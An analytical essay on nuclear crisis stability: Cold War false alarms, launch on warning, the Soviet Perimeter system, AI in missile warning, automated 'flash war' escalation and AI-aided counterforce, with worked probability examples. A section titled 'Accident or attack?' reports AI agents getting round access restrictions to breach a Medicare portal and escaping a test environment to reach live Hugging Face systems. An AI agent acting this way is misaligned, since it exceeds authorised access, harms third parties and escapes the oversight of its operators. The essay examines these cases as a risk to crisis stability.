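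On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had fed its data into the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), admitted that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The error must have been hard to spot, since engineers had designed the data to look like an attack. The conference stage gave senior officers time to establish that the alarm was false before anyone brought in the president.

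The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, gives the timings. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. In under two minutes, the command had sent its crews to start their engines. Six minutes in, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, displays at the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

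Officers doubted the warning from the beginning. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the command posts' displays disagreed, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents was replacing some zeros in a routine message with twos. Despite the officers' doubts, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, which is longer than a missile's flight. Hart and Goldwater reported that an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for such a conference was still running. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown also worried that after enough false alarms, officers might ignore a real one.

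The best-known story from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 incoming missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski held off phoning Carter until he had confirmation, and a minute before he planned to call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dated it to 3 June 1980. The missile numbers in Gates's account fit the June warning displays better. Gates was retelling someone else's memory, so memos from the time are better evidence of how close the system came to involving the president.

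On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had about ten minutes to judge a satellite warning of one American missile and then four more, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019). He dismissed it. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system had flaws. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could detect missiles only some minutes after the satellites could, as Physics Today explained. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* puts his decision less than five minutes into the alarm, when the lack of a radar detection may not yet have meant much. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

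Other safeguards remained after Petrov. The alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three layers of command above his centre. It says the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, and the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles unless nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. According to Chatham House, the preliminary command unlocks the chain of command so that it is ready to carry a launch order. If this is right, the popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong, but he did prevent a step that would have left the Soviet system less able to withstand a second mistake.

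### How much is a second sensor worth?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows what an officer should make of an alarm. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack is 1 per cent. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is

(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

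In 100,000 such situations, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. They would also give 99 false alarms in the other 99,000 situations. So 990 of the 1,089 alarms would be real, or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose an independent radar detects nothing. The radar detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time, so it would miss about 10 of the 990 real attacks and correctly show nothing in about 98 of the 99 false alarms. The chance of an attack drops to 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent.

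In the first-strike game, the threshold for striking was 1/3 with vulnerable forces and about 0.94 with survivable ones. Launching on a true warning corresponds to the outcome in which both sides strike, while launching on a false one starts the war. At a 91 per cent probability of attack, the state with vulnerable forces launches and the state with survivable forces waits. The radar report then shows that the warning was false, but the vulnerable state has already launched.

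The narrow gap between 91 and 94 per cent should not carry much weight, because if the initial chance of attack were 2 per cent instead of 1, a single alarm would raise it to 95 per cent. The better reason for the survivable state to be patient is that it loses only 5 points by waiting through a real attack, compared with 40 for the vulnerable state, and loses nothing if the radar reports in time to launch.

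The starting probability matters as much as the sensors. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack might be one in a million, the same satellite alarm would imply a probability of only 0.1 per cent. In a severe crisis with a 10 per cent chance of attack, one alarm implies more than 99 per cent, and a radar that detects nothing lowers this only to 53 per cent, still well above 1/3. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

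The radar also adds this much confidence only if it fails for different reasons from the satellite. Suppose the same software interprets data from both, and when it misreads the satellite data, it also misreads the radar data half the time. Two alarms would then imply a 95 per cent chance of attack, compared with 99.9 per cent if the alarms were independent. A military that used AI to merge its sensor data could therefore lose some of the protection that separate sensors gave it in 1980, even if the software made fewer errors overall.

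### Launching early

Launch on warning is meant to save silo missiles from destruction. American officials often call it "launch under attack", and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive, because the Soviet warheads might hit empty silos. As defence secretary in the late 1970s, he supported adding the option to the American war plan.

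Odom wanted to cancel it. He thought that warning systems were not good enough to show that the missile fields were under attack, and pointed out that the American missiles would be hitting empty Soviet silos. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Kennedy, had reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Another objection, which dates from the planning for the first American missiles, is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back if a warning proves false.

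A directive by President Reagan said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners with strong uncertainty about what it might do. This is sensible in principle, because an attacker who cannot rule out an early launch is deterred whether or not the president would order one. In practice, commanders have prepared for the early launch. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the military never accepted riding out an attack and had built a system that drove the president towards launching first. Blair called this "jamming" the president and wrote that nuclear exercises still included it.

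Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option of prompt launch because it complicates an enemy's plans and the president can always decline to use it. Blair wanted to give up both that option and the silo missiles, and rely on submarines. They agreed that the United States should make its command system harder to destroy. As the system becomes harder to destroy, the option of prompt launch adds less to deterrence, but the danger of launching on a false alarm stays the same.

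### Delegating the decision

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. According to Blair, the United States scaled this back at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control. But delegation helps in a crisis because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, so the president has less reason to act on the first alarm.

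Delegating authority to commanders in advance increases the number of people who could use it wrongly. If ten commanders each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly using their authority during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent. The authority would take effect when communications had failed, which is when commanders' judgement would be under the most strain and they would know least about what was happening elsewhere.

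### Perimeter and the "dead hand"

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill its leaders and cut the links to its missiles. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system that could retaliate even if this happened. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and look for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire special rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States.

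People still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The most important dispute is about how much control people had over the system. The National Security Archive describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers deep in a bunker could launch command rockets once the system had lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions. The rockets would then transmit launch orders directly to missiles in their silos. In other descriptions, those officers had less to do. Blair was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation to order a launch. Until Russia releases its records, outsiders cannot settle how much power those officers had to stop one.

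Perimeter arguably made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who trusted it could have waited out a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow if the alarm proved true. A system that waits for explosions is also safer than one that acts on satellite data, because sunlight on clouds cannot set it off. But Moscow did not announce Perimeter, so it could reassure Soviet leaders without doing much to deter American ones. Detecting an explosion also does not show who caused it or whether it was an accident.

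In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving the president too little time, and that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose a predetermined response and direct the forces. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI in general, said that nuclear command and control was the one area that gave him pause. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire similarly argues that AI should be used throughout the warning network, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

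Software can dismiss a false alarm by comparing sensors if somebody has foreseen the fault. Supporters of a dead hand could argue that a simple rule requiring satellites and radars to agree would have dismissed the June 1980 alarm in seconds. But after that alarm, NORAD's engineers added a program to catch a repeat of the error, and it failed to identify the same fault three days later. The United States could also preserve its ability to retaliate without a dead hand. Its submarines can already survive a first strike, and better protection for communications and leaders would let them receive a human order.

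### Does AI shorten or lengthen the time?

Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that AI could push governments towards launch on warning or delegating launch authority in advance, even if it is never used in nuclear weapons systems. If AI lets an enemy find and destroy conventional forces much faster, leaders may fear losing a war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. That fear is enough to create the pressure, even if the war would actually have moved more slowly. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Horowitz also expects leaders under time pressure to rely on fast, intuitive judgement rather than slower deliberation.

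Horowitz also presents the counterargument that faster detection could give leaders more time. He adds that nuclear powers already plan for a conventional war going badly wrong, so a rapid defeat would not catch them wholly unprepared.

Blair's timetable suggests how much decision time AI could add. The savings would come mainly from faster assessment, because satellites already detect a launch within about a minute. Ground radars see the missiles only after ten minutes or more, and software cannot bring the missiles into view sooner. If software made the first confidence report instant, the president could gain about three minutes, and assembling the conference faster might add a few more. That would be a substantial gain on top of seven minutes. The extra time helps most if the president spends it waiting for the radars, but an anxious military might use it to launch earlier.

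New weapons could cancel the gain. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors with the help of AI, get much closer to their targets before being detected and could cut the decision window to under ten minutes. The same article gives some reason to doubt the speed argument's premise. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks with AI helping to find them, and one analysis called the cycle of finding and striking a "90-second war". Rapid targeting did not bring rapid defeat, and the fighting went on for months. However, Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its conduct cannot show what a nuclear power would have feared in the first week.

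### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Whether leaders use extra minutes well depends on how much they trust the software. Horowitz's 2026 model divides the life of a new technology into three periods. At first, enthusiastic users trust the system more than its performance justifies. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even while it improves. With experience, their expectations become calibrated to what the system can do.

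He considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot some down. In the warning example, similar overtrust would make officers overestimate the chance of an attack. If they believe the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, they will take an alarm to mean a 91 per cent chance of attack when the true figure is 50 per cent.

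Undertrust also causes problems. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders that were already available. In a warning centre, officers might disregard software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz accepts that a little undertrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He expects the greatest danger when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before researchers have solved its safety problems.

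The model is simplified, and Horowitz says that real technologies may skip a period or return to an earlier one after an accident. The third period poses a particular problem for nuclear warning because officers get plenty of practice with false alarms, as the 147 conferences show, but have never seen a real nuclear attack. They can learn how often the software is wrong when it reports a missile, but they can estimate how often it would miss an attack only from tests and simulations. A long run of correctly dismissed alarms could also teach them to dismiss a real one.

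### AI in nuclear warning in 2026

Public information about AI in missile warning and launch decisions comes mostly from the United States and concerns warning. There is no sign that any government has let AI decide whether to launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

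Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and spot faulty sensors. A tool that checked the equipment could have helped in 1980. Judging whether a real launch is a threat is harder, because it takes political and military context that the software may lack. Agahi also cites the war with Iran as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has properly checked. AI helped to select targets in that war, and a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people.

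Militaries do not seem to be prioritizing nuclear uses of AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was giving these uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continued, such as protecting command networks from cyber attack. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is limited evidence, since a government would have good reason to keep such a project out of published requests. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that countries closely guard how they are building AI into their militaries.

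## Can automated systems escalate a conflict without an order?

Software could start or widen a conflict that leads leaders to consider using nuclear weapons, even if no government lets software launch them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, calls the extreme case a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described automated systems interacting so fast that fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control. There is no known example of a flash war, and Scharre argues by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

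### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of two federal regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, reconstructed the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 pm a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

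High-speed trading firms bought some of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, increasingly to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. According to the regulators' report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just after 2:45 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program's rule was based on the assumption that a busy market had plenty of buyers, but by then hardly any were left. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) calculated that the futures fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Accounts of a market fall of nearly 10 per cent include earlier losses since the previous day's close.

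At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices climbed, which suggests that the pause worked by breaking the feedback. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the stock market had no such mechanism and kept falling after the futures had stopped. The company had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the regulators' timings also put the turning point at the pause.

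A single pause that applied to everyone had steadied the futures market, but separate pauses by individual firms did some harm in the stock market. Many firms' share-trading programs halted automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were errors, and a significant number of those firms then withdrew from the market. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

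The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-speed traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In each of these accounts, programs following their instructions helped produce a result their owners had not ordered.

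### Response rules and speed

Suppose two states' automated forces each respond to an attack with *g* times the force they received. The first attack has a force of 1, and each response counts as one exchange.

| Exchanges | Time at ten a day | Time at one a second | Force if *g* = 1.2 | Force if *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 hours | 5 seconds | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 day | 10 seconds | 6.2 | 0.11 |
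| 20 | 2 days | 20 seconds | 38 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 2.6 days | 26 seconds | 114 | 0.003 |

If each attack is 1.2 times as large as the one before it (*g* = 1.2), force grows more than a hundredfold in 26 exchanges. At ten exchanges a day, this takes just under three days, which is long enough for leaders to telephone each other and order a halt. At one exchange a second, it takes less than half a minute, which is too short for anyone to intervene. If the response rule instead makes *g* 0.8, the fighting dies out at either speed, and the attacks total less than five times the size of the first.

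The two sides need not follow the same rule. As in Schelling's model of mutual fear, the outcome depends on whether the product of their reactions is less than one. If one side answers with 1.5 times what it receives and the other with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the fighting fades. A restrained side can therefore calm an aggressive one, but only by taking more damage than it inflicts in every round, which few governments would find easy to justify at home.

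A restrained rule can also cause escalation by mistake. Suppose a commander approves software that responds with nine-tenths of the force received, but its sensors overestimate that force by a third. The real value of *g* is then 0.9 × 4/3, or 1.2. Testing the software against a simulated enemy may not reveal the problem, because the outcome depends partly on the enemy's rule, which is secret. For much the same reason, AI Frontiers predicts that the first direct clash between rival military AI systems will happen in a live confrontation.

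People also have to understand what is going wrong before they can stop it. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly and leave no slack. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a chain of faults unfolded in 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. In eight minutes, automated systems responding to each other once a second would go through 480 exchanges.

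### Drones, air defence and cyber defence

Armed drones can be present before any fighting starts. A commander who fires a missile at a known radar has chosen the target, but one who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a disputed area may not know what it will encounter. If the drone is allowed to fire on its own when it detects a threat, then, as Scharre argues, its owner has potentially delegated the decision to start hostilities. Drones have already been involved in tense incidents in the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

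The loss of a drone kills no crew, so a government may respond mildly, which lowers *g*. But the government may also send drones where it would never risk a crew, which creates more chances for a clash.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that human crews can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while autonomous systems commit leaders to actions chosen in advance. Newer AI models handle broad instructions far better than the 2021 machines they described, but a model can still pursue an instruction in a way its owner never wanted. Copies of the same software may also make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

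Air defence can hit the wrong target, although it seems safer because destroying an incoming missile gives the other side no attack to answer. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery displayed an approaching ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so switching it to ready made it fire, and its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

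In the same campaign, a day after another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado, the pilot of an American F-16 found that a friendly Patriot radar had locked onto his aircraft, and he destroyed the radar. The strike killed nobody and the matter went no further. Scharre credits the people in charge of the Patriots with stopping individual errors from turning into many. He prefers the model of the American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks incoming rounds and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a person approves each engagement, so one mistake cannot lead automatically to another. Some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each engagement, and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automated defences.

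In cyber defence, the risk of escalation depends largely on where the software acts. A program that disconnects an infected computer affects nobody else, so its *g* is zero. One that enters the suspected attacker's network to stop an attack there gives the other side something to respond to. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened. Cyber operations have no flight time and use up no missiles, so the comparison with financial markets fits them better than it fits drones or air defence.

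### Where the comparison with markets fails

A missile can be fired only once, unlike the contracts that traders passed back and forth thousands of times in 2010. Suppose each side has 200 missiles, the first attack uses one, and *g* is 1.2, so each attack is 1.2 times the size of the one before. The side that fired first runs out during its thirteenth salvo, just before attacks reach a hundred times the size of the first. Running out of missiles limits the damage, but it may not calm anyone. A government that has used up its conventional missiles in an afternoon has good reason to think it is losing, and its remaining options may be worse.

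Distance also slows escalation, unless each side launches on warning. If each side waits for a missile to land after a 30-minute flight before responding, 26 exchanges take 13 hours, however fast the software is. They take less than half an hour if each side responds as soon as a satellite detects the launch, about a minute after it happens.

In other respects, war is worse than the comparison with the flash crash suggests. The main indices ended 6 May 2010 only about 3 per cent down, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Nobody has the authority to impose a pause on both sides, either. As Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

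Militaries can still build thresholds into their own systems, and the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests the stock market's circuit breakers as a model. In the example above, software that stopped and called an officer once force passed three times its starting level would stop at the seventh exchange. A pause by one side may work better in war than it did in the stock market, where each firm that withdrew left fewer buyers. If the other side's software only reacts to attacks, the exchange ends when one military stops firing.

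But if the enemy really is attacking, the pause leaves the defender exposed. An enemy who learned the threshold could keep every attack just below it, or time a large one for when the machines had stopped. This gives states a reason to want pauses agreed with each other as well as those they set on their own.

The biggest difference from a stock market crash is that leaders treat nuclear use as a separate decision, whereas no trade needs a president's approval, however far prices fall. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Nuclear weapons are also meant mostly for large targets chosen in advance, so militaries have little need for the rapid searching and striking that makes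 AI attractive elsewhere. Horowitz likewise expects leaders to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation.

This is a strong argument against a flash war that reaches nuclear use by itself. It is weaker against a flash war that stops at the nuclear threshold and leaves a president to decide what to do next. In the first-strike game, when waiting becomes less valuable to a state with vulnerable forces, that state strikes on a weaker suspicion. Half a minute of automated fighting that blinded satellites or cut command links could make waiting less valuable, and would also make an attack seem more likely. AI Frontiers adds that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them. Evidence about how people behave after machines have started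 the fighting comes mainly from wargames.

### Accident or attack?

An automated system can also set off a crisis when nobody is fighting. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicines. The agent used a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got around restrictions that blocked some of the information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it gained unauthorised access to non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

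The delay in discovering and reporting the breach matters more for crisis stability than the files do. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while searching for misbehaviour by its models. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency that received the email informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, five days later. OpenAI said it took a month to notify the government because it was checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had missed the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. The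 government did not know about the intrusion for 84 days, and OpenAI did not know for most of that time.

There have been other cases. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and breached live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September it disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour. These incidents are evidence of cyber ability because they involved working systems outside the company, but they show only the minimum that agents can do. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics and nobody had asked it to break in, so its breach cannot show how far a stronger model would get against a military network if a government told it to try.

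If an American or Chinese agent did the same thing to a computer that supports the other country's nuclear command, the victim would see a foreign program opening files without authorization. That could be espionage, preparation for an attack or an agent exceeding its instructions. The evidence needed to tell which, such as the agent's instructions and the record of what its operators knew, would be in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times also cites, adds that a third party might have taken over the agent. The victim might have only minutes to decide what had happened.

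A denial would hardly help. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival ordered the intrusion. An innocent government would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, so a denial would lower the chance only to 49 per cent. Handing over the agent's records would be more convincing. If an innocent government would do so 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one could produce convincing forgeries 5 per cent of the time, receiving the records would lower the chance from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. But even an innocent government might refuse, because the records would reveal how its software works. A hotline could carry the explanation quickly, but only after the rival had found out what the agent did.

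Australia was dealing with a company from an allied country, which volunteered the facts and was helping with the investigation. Rivals in a crisis would have neither advantage. Sisson therefore wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. That would rule out deliberately delegating the decision to an AI, but it would not necessarily stop an agent from acting without authority, as the Medicare agent did when it broke in.

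If accidental intrusions by AI agents become common, governments may stop assuming that every intrusion is a deliberate attack. This caution would make mistaken retaliation less likely, but it would also make it easier for a government that ordered an intrusion to blame a faulty agent.

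## Could AI make retaliatory forces vulnerable?

Leaders who are sure that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait out a false alarm or an unexplained cyber intrusion. AI could weaken that confidence by helping a rival find weapons that rely on hiding to survive. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike, and one that destroys them all a "splendid first strike". The hardest targets are nuclear-armed submarines and mobile launchers, the large missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China both use.

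### From finding a weapon to destroying it

An attacker has to complete five steps against each weapon.

| Step | Mobile launcher | Missile submarine | What AI could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Search satellite images, drone video and radio signals | Listen with sonar; look for wakes and magnetic disturbances | Sift more data and narrow the search area |
| Identify | Tell it from other trucks and decoys | Tell it from other submarines and background noise | Recognise each type's appearance or sound |
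| Track | Follow it until a weapon arrives | Keep contact, perhaps for weeks | Combine sensors and predict movements |
| Strike | Hit it before it moves away | Get a weapon close enough | Update the aim and coordinate attacks |
| Confirm | Look for wreckage | Listen for signs of destruction | Compare data from before and after |

Much of this work suits machine learning. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who appeared on 80,000 Hours with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, said the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read. Photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognise them. Horowitz adds that drones could watch launchers continuously, and that sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines.

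Better searching alone cannot make an attack reliable. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding a launcher, a 95 per cent chance of identifying it, a 90 per cent chance of tracking it until a weapon arrives and a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The chance of completing all four steps is about 73 per cent. Even if AI made the first three perfect, the total would rise only to 90 per cent. An attacker that can confirm which launchers survived can shoot at them again, but those launchers may have fired their missiles by then.

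Delay is a further obstacle. During a half-hour missile flight, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 30 kilometres, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover the circle. Cutting the delay to ten minutes reduces this to about 11, because the area shrinks with the square of the delay. Real launchers keep mostly to roads, which helps the attacker. But the defender can quadruple the area by doubling the launchers' speed, which does not require advanced AI.

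### The "new era of counterforce"

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. States have protected their weapons by hiding them, building many of them and hardening them, for example in reinforced silos. Better accuracy makes hardening less effective. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, according to Lieber and Press's own summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. At those rates, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. The improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI.

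Better sensors make forces harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process their data. Lieber and Press claimed only that finding mobile forces was getting easier, and they still called it a major challenge.

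Cold War history supports part of their case. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the late 1960s and 1970s. Networks of undersea microphones detected submarines hundreds of miles away, and quiet American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with submarines they were trailing at least three times. Many civilian analysts at the time thought such tracking was impossible. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked, but their history gives good reason for caution about reassuring assessments based on public information.

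Lieber and Press advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They thought restraint would gain little because the sensors and precise weapons needed for conventional war also threaten nuclear forces. They accepted that stronger counterforce could set off arms races. A rival that saw the United States following this advice would have more reason to build extra missiles and keep them ready to fire.

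### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *q*) launchers survive. The chance that none survives is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

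An attacker who wants a nine-in-ten chance of destroying all 100 launchers therefore needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each. The same attack would also have to destroy the silos, bombers and submarines. The arithmetic also explains Lieber and Press's concern about arms cuts. If the attacker's success rate is 99 per cent, cutting the launchers from 100 to 50 raises the chance that none survives from 37 to 61 per cent. But if the success rate is 90 per cent, the same cut raises that chance only to about 0.5 per cent, so the danger of cuts depends on how close the attacker's success rate already is to 100 per cent.

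These figures assume that launchers fail independently, but a shared command network could make them fail together. The 2026 roundtable introduction warns that cyber attacks could disconnect nuclear forces from the leaders who command them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker has penetrated the network and can block every launch order. Otherwise, each launcher still faces a 90 per cent chance of destruction. The added risk barely affects the average number of launchers able to retaliate, which falls from 10 to 9.5, but it raises the chance that none can retaliate from 0.003 per cent to 5 per cent.

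Nuclear powers guard against this with backups. According to Lalwani, the American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. An intruder would also have trouble testing malware, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a first strike.

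Shared failures can also ruin an attack. Suppose AI gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has learned to fool the software, in which case 50 survive. The average number of survivors then rises from 1 to about 6.

Missile defence might intercept missiles that survive the first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers this essential to the plan and notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If ten launchers survive and each fires one warhead, assigning four interceptors to each warhead gives about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten. If each missile also releases three convincing decoys, the defence has 40 objects to hit and roughly one interceptor for each, so the chance of stopping all ten warheads falls to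 about 0.3 per cent.

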